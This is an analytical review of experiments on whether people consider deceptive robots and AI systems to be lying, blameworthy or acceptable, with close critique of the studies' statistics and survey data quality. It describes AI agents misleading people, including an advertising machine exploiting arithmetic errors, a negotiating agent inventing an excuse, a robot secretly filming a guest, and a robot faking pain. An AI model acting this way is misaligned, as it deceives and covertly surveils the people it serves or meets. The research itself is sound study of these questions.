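The yes-or-no format hides other differences. Participants who thought the robot lied only in a manner of speaking had to give the same answer as those who thought it literally lied, and "no" may have sounded like a claim that Ken was honest. All the questions were about Ken, so participants could not answer that the hotel lied and used a robot to do it. Rosero and colleagues, by contrast, asked whether anyone else in the scenario had been deceptive. An option such as "Ken misled the guest but did not lie", or a confidence scale, would have made the 92% easier to interpret.

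Kneer calls for replications with other situations and methods, pictures of more and less humanlike robots, and laboratory experiments in which real robots deceive people. Kneer accepts that such robots may have no intentions under demanding philosophical theories, but thinks this matters little in practice because people's everyday assumptions determine how they treat robots. That is a fair reply if the aim is to predict how hotel guests will react, but it does not help to decide whether the guests are right.

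A footnote gives a reason to doubt that people always say such things about machines. In another experiment, by Kneer and Mikalonytė, participants were willing to call a robot's painting art, but not to say that the robot wanted to make a painting or believed it was making one.

### Scare quotes and polluted groundwater

Participants who say that a robot "knows" something may only be using a figure of speech. Stuart and Kneer (2021) tried to find out in *Guilty Artificial Minds*. Their story is about pollution and involves no lie. Jarvis manages a company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. In different versions, Jarvis is a human employee, a subcontracting company or a robot. The story states whether Jarvis knows about the pollution, and ends with either a dry season in which many people fall ill or a rainy one in which nobody does. Stuart and Kneer recruited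 614 people and kept 513, about 43 for each of the twelve versions.

After answering questions about blame and wrongness, participants saw the story again and rated four statements from 1 to 7: that Jarvis knew the groundwater would be polluted, "knew" it (in scare quotes), had information about it, and was aware of it. The pattern of ratings across the four statements did not differ significantly between the robot, the company and the human (p = 0.39), although Stuart and Kneer had expected people to prefer the weaker wordings for the robot.

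This only partly answers the worry about figures of speech. Participants did not have to choose between the sentences, so someone who thought the robot "knew" in a loose sense could agree with all four. The scare quotes may not have worked as intended, either. People who read them as meaning "didn't really know" should have rejected that sentence for a human who plainly did know, but the wording made little difference for any of the three. The story again states outright that Jarvis knows, so agreement may show little more than that people had read it.

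The answers about desire are more informative, because the story does not mention what Jarvis wants. Participants tended to disagree that Jarvis wanted to pollute the groundwater, and they disagreed about equally for all three kinds of agent. But their reasons could have differed by agent, because they might have thought that a farm worker wants a good harvest and that a robot wants nothing.

The findings on blame complicate the hotel example. When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the human or the company, whether or not it had known about the pollution. They also blamed a robot that knowingly polluted less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect, because people usually receive more blame when the results are worse. They favour the explanation that real harm makes people look for a human to hold responsible.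 They also suggest that people use blame to teach a lesson, and would rather teach it to a human once harm has occurred.

The evidence that people blame a robot less than a human after serious harm is fairly strong, with p-values below 0.007. The evidence that harm lowers the robot's blame is weaker. The effect was just significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and just short of significance when it didn't (p = 0.078). The first finding alone suggests that the equal blame in the hotel scenario, where a guest merely didn't get to see the manager, doesn't extend to serious harm.

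### When nobody says what the chatbot thinks

Ken and Jarvis are fictional robots whose thoughts the narrator reports, whereas users of a real chatbot see only its text. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), 28 people judged a scenario in which an AI system helping someone plan a holiday makes increasingly fantastical suggestions. Fifteen called this bad behaviour, four called it good, and nine gave mixed answers. Those who called it bad mostly described it as a hallucination, meaning a false statement with no intention behind it. Far fewer used words such as "lying" or "misleading". One participant explained that AI is good at predicting what text fits, but not at checking facts.

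The sample is small, the scenario is comic, and the user seems to realise that the suggestions are invented. The scenario also gives no motive for a lie, whereas Ken had one. Any of these differences, and not only the missing word "thinks", could help explain the contrast with Kneer's 92%. To isolate the word's effect, researchers could rerun the hotel story but describe the robot's access to Mary's calendar instead of its thoughts.

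*Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025) found a similar pattern with irony. In the experiment, 59 people read replies that did not fit the conversation. Some believed that an AI had written the replies, and others believed that a human had. Participants were less likely to take the AI's replies as ironic and more likely to take them as misunderstandings. When they saw irony, they were about equally likely to consider it sarcastic or humorous, whoever the speaker was. This resembles the conditional result in the hotel scenario. People are less likely to see an intention behind a machine's words, but when they do, they interpret it much as they would a person's.

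According to *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people's beliefs about what goes on in a language model depend partly on how videos present it to them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Colombatto and Fleming in which most of a representative American sample ascribed at least some conscious experience to ChatGPT, and frequent users did so more. A survey about lying chatbots might therefore get different answers from heavy users than from people who rarely use them.

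People might say that a chatbot lied without having a considered belief that it has a mind. Lee and Hahn (2024), in *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots*, had 137 Koreans talk with a chatbot named Allen about a stressful experience. To measure whether participants unconsciously credited Allen with a mind, they showed them a cartoon in which Allen tells a white lie about an unwanted gift, and asked whether Allen had lied and why. To measure conscious opinions, they had participants rate statements such as that Allen could think by itself or feel pain. The average rating was only 2.9 out of 7. They used separate measures because earlier research had found that people may treat a computer as a social partner while insisting that it is only a machine. Similarly, people who say that Ken lied could be giving a quick social reaction that they would qualify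 on reflection.

Some researchers avoid the question of intention. Zhan, Xu and colleagues surveyed 220 people about ChatGPT and interviewed 12. They counted any false, inaccurate or misleading output as "banal" deception, and participants had most often encountered oversimplified and outdated information. Neither would be a lie by Kneer's criteria unless the system also classified its statement as false and aimed to mislead.

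People may still be stricter with a chatbot that makes an honest mistake than with a human who does. The University of Graz, where Kneer now works, describes a preliminary study in which more than 3,000 participants imagined asking at an airport which gate their flight leaves from. If a human gave the wrong gate but had a good reason, such as that the flight normally leaves from there, participants considered the exchange successful. They accepted only correct information from a chatbot. Participants were judging whether communication had succeeded, not whether anyone had lied, but the result suggests that people may give more weight to truth and less to the speaker's reasons when the speaker is a chatbot. Kneer now leads a project on what people expect from conversations with AI, and HERA's *NIHAI* summary of it lists further studies comparing chatbots with human speakers as in preparation.

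## AI agents that mislead customers, clients and citizens at work

Ken misled the hotel guest as part of his job. Kneer asked whether Ken lied and deserved blame, but not whether a machine may mislead people as part of its work. Sarkadi and colleagues asked about five workers whose employer or client might want some deception: a manager's secretary, a company's marketing expert, a lawyer, a spokesperson for a large pharmaceutical company, and a spokesperson for a government. Each participant read all five stories in random order, with an AI as the worker for 219 participants and a human for the other 205.

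The stories also came in three versions, in which the participant benefited from the deception, was its target, or observed deception between strangers. Combined with the two kinds of worker, these versions gave the study a 2 × 3 design. The worker never gained anything personally.

The workplace study covers machines that decide for themselves to deceive outsiders on behalf of the person or organisation they work for. None of its six conditions resembles Maria's case, in which the robot deceives the person it serves for her own good. Castelfranchi had treated this kind of deception as a separate type.

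### An advertisement with no false statements

Sarkadi and colleagues print the version of the advertising story that is about strangers. A business has an AI marketing machine with all the skills of an honest human marketing expert. The machine would never give false information, but it can create misleading advertisements that are very profitable for the business. For example, it realises that most people wrongly think a quarter is more than a third, and uses this mistake to make a deal look like better value than a competitor's. A shopper might then choose a quarter-kilo pack over a rival's third of a kilo at the same price, even though every number in the advertisement is correct.

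This is deception without a lie, like Mary's answer about Valentino's illness. Unlike Mary's listener, who had no way of knowing about her date, the shopper could work out the truth with some arithmetic. Sarkadi and colleagues compare the advertisement to what the philosopher Roy Sorensen calls passive a priori deception, in which the deceiver relies on the target's own faulty reasoning. They add that even Kant, who rejected all lies, would have permitted it.

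The story is therefore a mild test of whether people accept deceptive AI. It also mentions an honest expert and rules out false information, which reassures readers. Someone who finds this machine acceptable might still object to one that invents a discount. To find out how much the literal truth matters, researchers would need to compare the story's ratings with those of a version in which the machine lies.

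Real AI agents now mislead people in similar ways. *Trilemma* (2026) tests AI agents that negotiate over work on behalf of their users. One agent, whose user wanted to avoid a colleague, accepted another appointment and then gave it as the reason the user couldn't take on a task. When the user had no such preference, the agent asked to move the appointment and accepted the task.

### Almost the same ratings for humans and machines

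Participants rated permissibility, trust, their willingness to acquire the worker's services, and the responsibility of each party on a scale from 0 to 10. Sarkadi and colleagues analysed one score per participant for each measure, so they must have combined the answers to the five stories. They used linear regression to estimate the difference between groups while holding constant participants' age, gender, education, income, social status, religiosity and political views. The table below shows the estimated difference between the AI and the human on each measure. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, mostly calculated from the published standard errors.

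| Measure | AI rating minus human rating | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Permissibility of the deceiver's behaviour | 0.02 | −0.33 to 0.37 |
| Permissibility of using the deceiver's services | 0.04 | −0.37 to 0.45 |
| Trust | −0.01 | −0.42 to 0.40 |
| Willingness to acquire the services | 0.03 | −0.38 to 0.44 |
| Responsibility of the beneficiary | −0.53 | −0.91 to −0.16 |
| Responsibility of the deceiver | −0.30 | −0.65 to 0.05 |

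The paper doesn't give average ratings, but readers can estimate them from the regression coefficients and the make-up of the sample. Participants rated the permissibility of the deceiver's behaviour at about 7 out of 10, and trust and willingness to buy at nearly 7. The study had no condition with an honest worker, so these seemingly high ratings don't show how much trust a worker loses by deceiving people. An honest worker might have scored 9 for trust, or might also have scored 7.

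### How to read a difference of 0.02

A difference of 0.02 points with a standard error of 0.18 is a null result, meaning the researchers did not detect a difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.33 to 0.37, so people might still judge the machine up to about a third of a point more harshly or more leniently than the human.

A third of a point is small compared with how much people's ratings varied. The standard deviation of the permissibility ratings was about 2.1, so even the ends of the interval are less than a fifth of a standard deviation from zero, below the usual value for a small effect. The data therefore rule out a medium or large difference in average ratings between the two groups, but not a slight one. If the true difference were 0.2 points, a study of this size would miss it about four times out of five.

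Sarkadi and colleagues instead argue from statistical power. They put their power at 0.99 for an effect size of 0.1, so they conclude that any difference they failed to detect must be very small or non-existent. But an effect size of 0.1 can mean several things, and they don't specify which. With a standard error of 0.18, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a point between human and AI. For a 99% chance, the difference would have to be nearly 0.8 points, more than a third of a standard deviation. The confidence interval is a better basis for their conclusion because it depends on the data they collected.

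Researchers can test whether two groups are practically equal by deciding in advance how large a difference would matter, then checking whether the whole confidence interval falls within that limit. This result would pass with a limit of half a point but not a quarter of a point.

Combining the five stories can also hide opposite effects that cancel out. If people were one point more lenient towards a machine that writes advertisements but a quarter of a point stricter towards a machine in each of the other four jobs, the average difference would be zero. This is quite possible, since an AI that speaks for a government might alarm people who don't mind one that sells groceries. Every participant judged all five stories, so the researchers could have compared them, but they list this as future work.

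The participant's own stake had no detectable effect either, but that null result is weaker. Compared with the version about strangers, participants rated the deceiver's behaviour 0.09 points more permissible when they themselves benefited and 0.27 points less permissible when they were the target. The gap between these two versions is larger, at 0.36 points, but the regression compares each only with the version about strangers. The three versions fall in the same order on trust and both other acceptance measures. The same people answered all of these questions, so the other measures are not independent confirmation, and a gap of this size could easily be chance. But it is too early to say that people judge a machine that deceives them the same way as one that deceives others for their benefit.

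Sarkadi and colleagues suggest that participants were lenient because the workers were doing what their jobs required. They also point out that, unlike in a negotiation study by Mell and colleagues, nothing had nudged participants towards approval. The explanation about job requirements is plausible but untested. Sarkadi and colleagues could test it by describing a machine that misleads customers against its employer's instructions.

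*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* cites evidence that people judge a human as more wrong and more blameworthy than an AI that performs the same harmful action. Stuart and Kneer also found that people blame the human more when the harm is serious, whereas the advertising machine only costs shoppers a little money.

### Responsibility for the beneficiary, the deceiver and the maker

Participants held the person or organisation that gained from the deception 0.53 points less responsible when the deceiver was an AI (p = 0.006), the clearest difference between human and AI deceivers. Sarkadi and colleagues compared humans and AI on six measures, and the result just meets the significance threshold of about 0.008, rather than 0.05, that a strict correction for multiple tests would require.

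However, this comparison has a confound. People who read about a human deceiver could hold two parties responsible, while people who read about an AI could hold three, because the survey added the developers. The second group may have assigned the beneficiary less responsibility because the developers shared it, not because the deceiver was a machine. Listing the human deceiver's employer or trainer as a third party would have made the comparison better.

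*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged a human user and an AI system in scenarios that either included or left out the developer. Including the developer did not significantly change the gap in blame between the user and the AI. This is only limited reassurance, because both ratings could fall while the gap stayed the same.

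Participants in the workplace study rated each party's responsibility on a separate slider rather than dividing up a fixed amount. The estimated averages are about 7 for the beneficiary, 7.5 for the deceiver and 7 for the developers, so people who read about an AI assigned more responsibility in total than people who read about a human. Most also seem to have accepted that a machine can be responsible. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* argues instead that responsibility belongs to the people who design a system and delegate tasks to it, and never to the system.

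Sarkadi and colleagues write that participants held the AI deceiver less responsible than the human one, and explain this by noting that a human could have chosen another job. But the difference was 0.30 points with a standard error of 0.18, which is not statistically significant. The difference may be real, but it is too early to explain it.

If people blame the beneficiary less, companies and individuals may have more reason to leave dishonest work to machines. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* starts from the idea that people often refrain from profitable dishonesty because they don't want to seem dishonest to themselves or others. Delegating the task to a machine may weaken that restraint. One of the paper's examples is a rental pricing algorithm that engaged in unlawful price fixing after its makers had marketed it as a way to find every opportunity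 to raise prices. However, half a point is a small reduction in a responsibility rating of about 7, and the participants rated imaginary beneficiaries, not a landlord who had overcharged them.

### Education, income and politics

Sarkadi and colleagues' claim that politically conservative people trust deceivers more conflicts with their own regression table. In the table, each step towards the conservative end of the 11-point scale goes with 0.04 points less trust, and the difference is not significant. Political views predicted only how responsible participants held the deceiver, which rose by 0.18 points with each step towards the conservative end.

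They also write that people with better education, income and social status accept deceptive AI more, perhaps because they have more experience with new technology. Of these, only social status significantly predicted any of the four acceptance measures. Participants rated their own status from 0 to 10, and each step was associated with an increase in acceptance of between 0.16 and 0.27 points. Someone who claims high status isn't necessarily well off, though. The analysis also combined human and AI deceivers, so it doesn't show whether high-status people are especially tolerant of AI.

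Education had some significant effects on responsibility ratings, but these depend on a very small comparison group. The regression compares each level of education with the 3.1% of the sample, about 13 people, who had only vocational training or had not attended high school. Compared with this group, high school graduates held the beneficiary 1.44 points less responsible, and people with postgraduate degrees held it 1.52 points less responsible. These figures are almost the same, so ratings did not fall steadily with education beyond high school. Most likely, the 13 people gave unusually high ratings. Zhan and colleagues, including Sarkadi, later found that education influenced how people assigned responsibility for misleading output from ChatGPT. That makes a real effect more plausible, but the workplace study is poor evidence for one.

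### Religious participants, or participants who choose high numbers

Religiosity was the strongest and most consistent predictor. Each step up an 11-point scale from "Not religious" to "Very religious" predicted an increase of 0.21 to 0.38 points on each of the seven measures. The predicted difference in trust between the two ends of the scale was 3.7 points. More religious participants found the deception more permissible and trusted the deceiver more, but they also held the deceiver, the beneficiary and the developers more responsible for it.

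Sarkadi and colleagues take this as a finding about religion. They suggest that religious people see AI designers as having the power to decide who may deceive, and they call for research on how different faiths view AI. But the question about responsibility asked who should answer for a deception that had come to light, which most people would probably take as a question about blame. Someone can find an act permissible and still hold people fully responsible for it, but it would be odd for one group to be both the most approving and the most inclined to blame.

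A simpler explanation is that some participants prefer the upper end of any scale. They would rate themselves as very religious and also give high ratings for permissibility, trust and responsibility, which would make religiosity appear to predict everything. The same habit would affect the other self-ratings, and the table fits this quite well. Across the seven measures, 20 of the 21 coefficients for religiosity, social status and political conservatism are positive. The sample averages are also suspiciously similar. Participants rated their own religiosity, conservatism and status at about 6.5 on average, and their average answers to every question about the stories were about 7 to 7.5.

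This habit may not explain the whole pattern. If it did, the three self-ratings should predict trust about equally well, but religiosity was a much better predictor than political views. Sarkadi and colleagues posted their data online, so researchers could help test this by subtracting each person's average rating from all of that person's answers and checking whether religiosity still predicts anything.

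### Careless answers

Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where Sarkadi and colleagues recruited, often give high ratings out of habit. Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, tested this with 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who agree with one should disagree with the other, so their answers should be negatively correlated. Most pairs were on two other survey platforms, Prolific and CloudResearch Connect, but on Mechanical Turk 26 of the 27 had a significant positive correlation.

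Kay explains that careless people often give the same answer many times in a row or switch between neighbouring answers such as "agree" and "strongly agree". Some people's answers are then consistently higher than others', which makes any two questions seem related. Random clicking would only push these correlations towards zero. The only pair on Mechanical Turk without a significant positive correlation asked whether people considered themselves Democrats or Republicans. Kay suspects that participants answered that pair more carefully. If the same was true in the workplace study, that would help explain why political views were a weaker predictor than religiosity.

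Sarkadi and colleagues removed nearly half of their recruits for failing attention checks or not finishing. This must have helped, but perhaps not enough. After Kay used common checks to exclude 47% of one Mechanical Turk sample, two thirds of the pairs of contradictory items were still positively correlated.

Shimoni and Axelrod (2025), in *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, found something similar by asking people the same questions twice in different words. Among ordinary workers, the average correlation between the two sets of answers was only 0.11. When the researchers excluded everyone who failed simple checks, such as whether a marathon runner would be tired after a race in extreme heat, the correlation rose only to 0.16. Among "master" workers, whom Amazon selects for good performance, it was above 0.7. The ordinary workers also gave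 higher ratings on average, and varied them less from one question to the next.

Both teams collected their data in 2024, and Mechanical Turk was probably more reliable when Sarkadi and colleagues used it, but the decline had already begun. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* cites evidence that quality had fallen since 2015, and notes that poor responses can strengthen a correlation or reverse it. Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The burden for high quality online data collection lies with researchers*, argue that the platform is not solely to blame and that good data depend on how researchers design their studies and screen participants. Sarkadi and colleagues could have included a few questions for which a high rating meant disapproval, to identify people who always choose high numbers.

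Careless answers also affect the null result, because people who ignore a story can't respond to whether it is about a human or an AI, and so pull the measured difference towards zero. If a third of the final sample answered this way, the interval for attentive readers would be about one and a half times as wide, from roughly −0.5 to 0.55 points, which would still exclude a large difference. Careless answers would not create a false difference between human and AI, because the researchers assigned people to the conditions at random. They could create false correlations with religiosity, which was not randomly assigned.

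### Answers written by AI

Sarkadi and colleagues appear to have written their paper in 2022, so they probably collected their survey answers before ChatGPT came out at the end of November that year. Anyone who repeats the survey now has to make sure that participants answer for themselves. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They recorded when participants copied the questions and pasted in text from elsewhere, and asked them whether they had used AI. They suspected AI-written answers from 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk.

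These are estimates, since Xu and Malkin couldn't know who had used AI. Copying and pasting alone is weak evidence of AI use. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question, but some of them may only have been looking up a word. Researchers can also miss AI-written answers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), only 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers online reported seeing any. About one in seven of those 44 kept such answers without treating them differently.

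Xu and Malkin found that suspected AI users also answered multiple-choice questions differently from other participants, so studies that rely on sliders may also be affected. For instance, suspected AI users were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms. Only 67% of them passed a simple comprehension question, compared with 91% of the other participants. Current chatbots answer that question correctly, so these people had probably used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest themselves.

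By 2026, researchers also had to look for AI agents that can complete a whole survey on their own. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) used five tests to detect them, including typing patterns and instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. The tests flagged 6% of participants on Prolific and 41% on Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% of people who took the survey in person. Some of the online participants flagged may have been humans who looked up answers or pasted text.

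Zhang and colleagues also asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, a question similar to those in studies of deceptive AI. The average rating was 2.47 among flagged participants and 1.04 among the rest. As a result, the Mechanical Turk sample looked much more accepting of this use of AI, with an average of 2.33 compared with 0.86 among people tested in person. Without the flagged answers, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22 and the difference was no longer significant. A new survey about deceptive machines at work could overstate public approval in the same way. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, so researchers without an account will have to run such a survey elsewhere.

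## A care robot, a hidden camera and a robot that complains of pain

The workplace study averaged the answers to five stories, so it could not show whether people judge some kinds of machine deception more harshly than others. Rosero and colleagues compared three kinds, using one story for each. On average, participants approved of the lie to Maria, disapproved of a shop robot that falsely complained of soreness, and strongly disapproved of a cleaning robot that secretly filmed a guest. These gaps are large, but the stories differ in much more than the kind of deception.

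### Danaher's three types

In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher sorts robot deception by what the robot misleads people about. In external state deception, the robot misleads someone about the world outside itself, as Maria's robot does about her husband. In superficial state deception, it seems to have an ability or inner state that it lacks, such as a feeling. In hidden state deception, it conceals an ability or inner state that it has. For example, a robot might turn its eyes away from someone while filming them with a concealed camera.

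Danaher thinks external state deception raises no special ethical problem for robots. If a lie would be wrong for a person to tell, it would be wrong for a robot too. However, *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on social robots and consent, notes that people may trust a robot's factual statements more than a person's memory because they assume the robot is looking things up online.

More controversially, Danaher argues that superficial state deception is usually not deception at all. People cannot see into a partner's mind, so they judge whether the partner's affection is genuine by how the partner behaves. Danaher holds that they should judge robots the same way, a view he calls ethical behaviourism. The view concerns what counts as evidence of feelings, not what feelings are. On this view, a robot can still mislead people if its behaviour is inconsistent, for instance if it acts affectionately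 but works against its user's interests. Critics such as Sherry Turkle reply that simulated feeling is never real feeling, however convincing the behaviour.

Danaher considers hidden state deception the most serious type because it can amount to betrayal. He draws on the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin relations, such as buying something from a stranger, and thick ones, such as friendship, which involve a shared history and a duty of loyalty. If a companion robot builds a thick relation with someone and secretly gathers information for a company, it breaks that duty.

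### The rented house and the couch

Rosero and colleagues' scenario for hidden state deception is about Alex, who has booked a house through a home-sharing app. Alex reads about a string of robberies in the area but can't cancel. At the house, a robot housekeeper cleans daily and shows no sign of other abilities. It records video without Alex's knowledge as it works, including while Alex is there.

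In the story for superficial state deception, researchers have placed a robot in a home goods store to see how the staff adjust to it. The robot cannot have feelings, but it chats with its co-workers to form bonds with them. While helping a worker named Anita carry a large couch, it says, "I'll be feeling really sore tomorrow," and complains about the pay. Anita is concerned, tells it to stop, and asks another worker to help her instead.

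Rosero and colleagues recruited 507 people through Prolific and kept 498 who gave usable answers. Each participant read one story, chosen at random, and rated their approval before seeing any question containing the word "deceptive", so that word could not have influenced the ratings.

| | Lie to Maria | Secret recording of Alex | Complaint to Anita |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of deception | External state | Hidden state | Superficial state |
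| Participants with reported answers | 169 | 161 | 166 |
| Mean approval (−100 to 100) | 22.7 | −74.6 | −39.3 |
| Mean deceptiveness (0 to 100) | 62.4 | 78.3 | 60.4 |
| "Yes", it was deceptive | 55% | 73% | 55% |
| "No" | 22% | 7% | 22% |
| "Not sure" | 22% | 20% | 23% |

The differences in approval are too large to be due to chance. Even the smallest, between the recording and the complaint, is 35 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 24 to 47. But a sizeable minority probably disapproved of the lie in Maria's case, since the standard deviation of approval ratings was 59 points.

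Participants found the lie to Maria and the complaint to Anita about equally deceptive, but their approval of the two differed by 62 points. How deceptive something seems therefore doesn't reliably predict whether people will accept it. The choice of story accounted for about 35% of the variation in approval but only 6% of the variation in ratings of deceptiveness.

Maria's robot told her something it knew to be false, yet 38 people said it was not deceptive. Some of them may have heard "deceptive" as an accusation and answered "no" because they thought the robot had behaved well. If so, the question about deceptiveness partly measured approval.

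### Is a false complaint deceptive?

Philosophers and roboticists disagree about whether a robot deceives people when it expresses feelings, so Rosero and colleagues predicted that more participants would be unsure about the complaint than about the other two behaviours. This prediction was wrong, and they suggest that the issue may divide the public less than it divides researchers. But people can be divided without being unsure, if some are confident the answer is yes and others are confident it is no. How the answers were split is more relevant, and the split was almost the same for the complaint as for the lie to Maria.

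Danaher's argument is about what someone in Anita's position should believe, given only the robot's behaviour. The participants had better evidence than Anita, because they had read that the robot has no feelings. The fact that more than half of them called the complaint deceptive is therefore not strong evidence against Danaher. In a fairer test, participants would read only what the robot says and does, then decide for themselves whether it feels anything.

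Participants may also have objected less to the robot's false feelings than to their consequences. Rosero and colleagues point out that another worker had to carry the couch because of a pain that didn't exist, which participants may have seen as manipulation. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) describes a similar tactic in cleaning robots that asked people to step aside. One said, "I'm just a poor cleaner who has to do its job." Stepping aside takes little effort, so people might well mind this less. In the field study *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, only 21% of the older adults who met an emotionally expressive robot found it deceptive. The robot's designers had deliberately kept the emotional deception mild.

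### When one norm overrides another

Rosero and colleagues use a theory by the computer scientist Will Bridewell and the philosopher Alistair Isaac to explain why people accept some deception. Bridewell and Isaac argue in *Reasoning About Deceit* that standing norms govern ordinary conversation. People expect each other to be truthful, polite, brief and relevant, but these norms can conflict. When a bad singer asks a friend for an opinion of their singing, the friend may put politeness ahead of honesty. A computer could represent the norms as a ranked list of goals and look for a reply that satisfies as many as possible.

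Bridewell and Isaac reserve the term "deception proper" for cases in which an ulterior motive outranks the standing norms, as when a salesman cares more about selling a car than about telling the truth. Rosero and colleagues use "deception" more broadly, for acts that break the norm of honesty, including those that serve a more important norm. On their account, people justify a deception by naming the norm that took priority. Someone who defends the lie to Maria by saying that it spared her pain ranks the norm against causing needless pain above honesty.

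This is a reasonable description of how people defend white lies, but the study doesn't test it. Either result would fit the theory, since one can say that the other norm was stronger if participants approve of a lie and weaker if they disapprove. To test the theory, researchers would have to keep the lie the same and vary what it achieves. For instance, some participants could read that the truth would upset Maria for a minute, and others that it would upset her for days.

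### Sorting the justifications

To analyse the open answers, the researchers collected common justifications in pilot tests and settled on two themes for each story. Three of them then sorted every answer independently and discussed their differences until they agreed. Rosero and colleagues don't report how often the three agreed before the discussion, a figure that would have shown how clear the categories were.

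| | Lie to Maria | Secret recording of Alex | Complaint to Anita |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a reason that fitted a theme | 98 of 169 | 38 of 161 | 45 of 166 |
| More common theme | Preventing harm (64) | Robberies or safety (23) | Forming social bonds (44) |
| Less common theme | Sparing Maria's feelings (34) | Checking the robot's cleaning (15) | Scientific research (1) |
| Said it could not be justified | 10 | 58 | 38 |
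| Mentioned programming or a robot's inability to deceive | 14 | 25 | 46 |

The two themes for Maria overlap. One participant answered that the truth would probably upset her. The researchers filed this under "preventing harm", but it could just as well be a reason about her feelings. The total of 98 is therefore more informative than the split between 64 and 34. Even the total depends on the coding rules, which required a justification of the lie to refer to Maria's state of mind. An answer that mentioned only the difficulty of calling her doctor every time would not have counted.

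The stories also differ in how much they explain the deception. Maria's story offers several reasons for the lie, including that her doctor can't deal with every request. Alex's story gives no reason for the recording, so participants had to guess at one from the news about robberies or the robot's cleaning duties. If the story had said that the police asked for the recordings, many more people might have offered a justification.

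Some participants may have been guessing at the robot's purpose rather than defending what it did. One wrote that the video might be useful for troubleshooting, which explains the recording without endorsing it.

The publisher's news release, *Will humans accept robots that can lie?*, overstated the opposition when it reported that most participants considered the hidden recording unjustifiable. Only 58 of the 161 participants (36%) said so. They were a majority only among the 96 who either gave a recognised justification or said the recording could not be justified.

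### Who else deceived Alex?

When Rosero and colleagues asked whether anyone besides the robot had been deceptive, 111 of the 161 people who read about Alex named the property's owner or manager, even though the story never mentions one. Another 16 named the robot's programmer or creator, and only 32 thought the robot alone had been deceptive. For the other two stories, about three quarters of participants named nobody else.

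Danaher had recommended asking whose motives a robot's signals serve, which he calls the Cyrano de Bergerac question. In Edmond Rostand's play, Cyrano writes love letters for Christian to send to Roxane, and she falls in love with Christian because of Cyrano's words. The participants who read about Alex seem to have asked the same question, although the story didn't prompt them to. They looked for someone who would want video of a guest, since a cleaning robot has no use for it.

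The paper's abstract concludes instead that people see the hidden recording as coming more from the robot's designers than from the robot. The counts don't support this, since seven times as many participants named the owner or manager as named the programmer or creator. The survey also didn't ask participants to compare the robot's share of the deception with anyone else's.

The answers about Anita are harder to understand. Seventeen people named Anita or her co-workers as deceivers, although the robot had misled Anita. Only one named the researchers who had put the robot in the store. Some participants may have misread the story or felt that the question required them to name someone.

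### What participants thought they were judging

Rosero and colleagues also asked participants which behaviour they had in mind when they gave their ratings. This checked comprehension, since a person who approved of Maria's robot might have been thinking of how it monitors her health. About 64% of those who read about Maria explicitly named the lie. In the other two scenarios, 60% named the secret recording and 72% named the complaint of pain.

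Kneer excluded people who failed a comprehension check, but Rosero and colleagues kept everyone in their analysis. Keeping everyone preserves the groups that random assignment created and retains people who understood the story but answered vaguely, for example by writing "talking". However, some ratings may be about the wrong behaviour as a result.

This can't have made much difference to the main finding about the recording. Even if all 97 people who named the recording had chosen −100, the other 64 must have averaged about −36 or lower to produce the overall mean of −74.6. They clearly disapproved of something, and the story contains little else to disapprove of. No such calculation is possible for the ratings for Maria and Anita. Rosero and colleagues have posted their data online, so other researchers could check whether the results change when they include only people who named the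 intended behaviour.

### Human versions in the pilot

The main study had no human baseline, but an earlier pilot included human versions of all three stories, with about 55 people reading each version. In the pilot, 71% called the robot's lie to Maria deceptive, compared with 42% for a human's lie. Only 31% called the robot's complaint of pain deceptive, compared with 64% for the human's. The difference for the secret recording was smaller and not statistically significant.

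This suggests that whether people judge robots more strictly or more leniently than humans depends on the story. One possible reason for the difference over the complaint is that a person who falsely claims to be sore is obviously shirking, whereas readers may take the same words from a robot as meaningless chatter. But the researchers revised the stories after the pilot, partly because few participants had identified the complaint as the behaviour in question. In the main study, 55% called the robot's complaint deceptive, up from 31% in the pilot. The researchers also didn't ask about approval in the pilot, so its results can't show whether people would have approved more of a human carer who told Maria the same lie.

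### One story for each type

Rosero and colleagues conclude that people distinguish between the three types of deception and approve of them to different degrees. But each type appears in only one story. Maria's robot lies to a woman with severe dementia to spare her pain. The cleaning robot invades a guest's privacy, apparently for someone else's benefit. The shop robot's complaint leaves a colleague with extra work. Any of these differences, rather than the type of deception, could explain why approval varied.

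Kay and Richter (1977), in *The Category-Confound*, described this problem as a frequent error in social psychology. Their example was an experiment that uses one man and one woman as experimenters to test the effect of the experimenter's sex. Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, argue that such a study effectively has a sample size of one, however many participants it has. Adding participants would make the comparison between that man and that woman more precise, but it wouldn't show whether other men and women differ in the same way.

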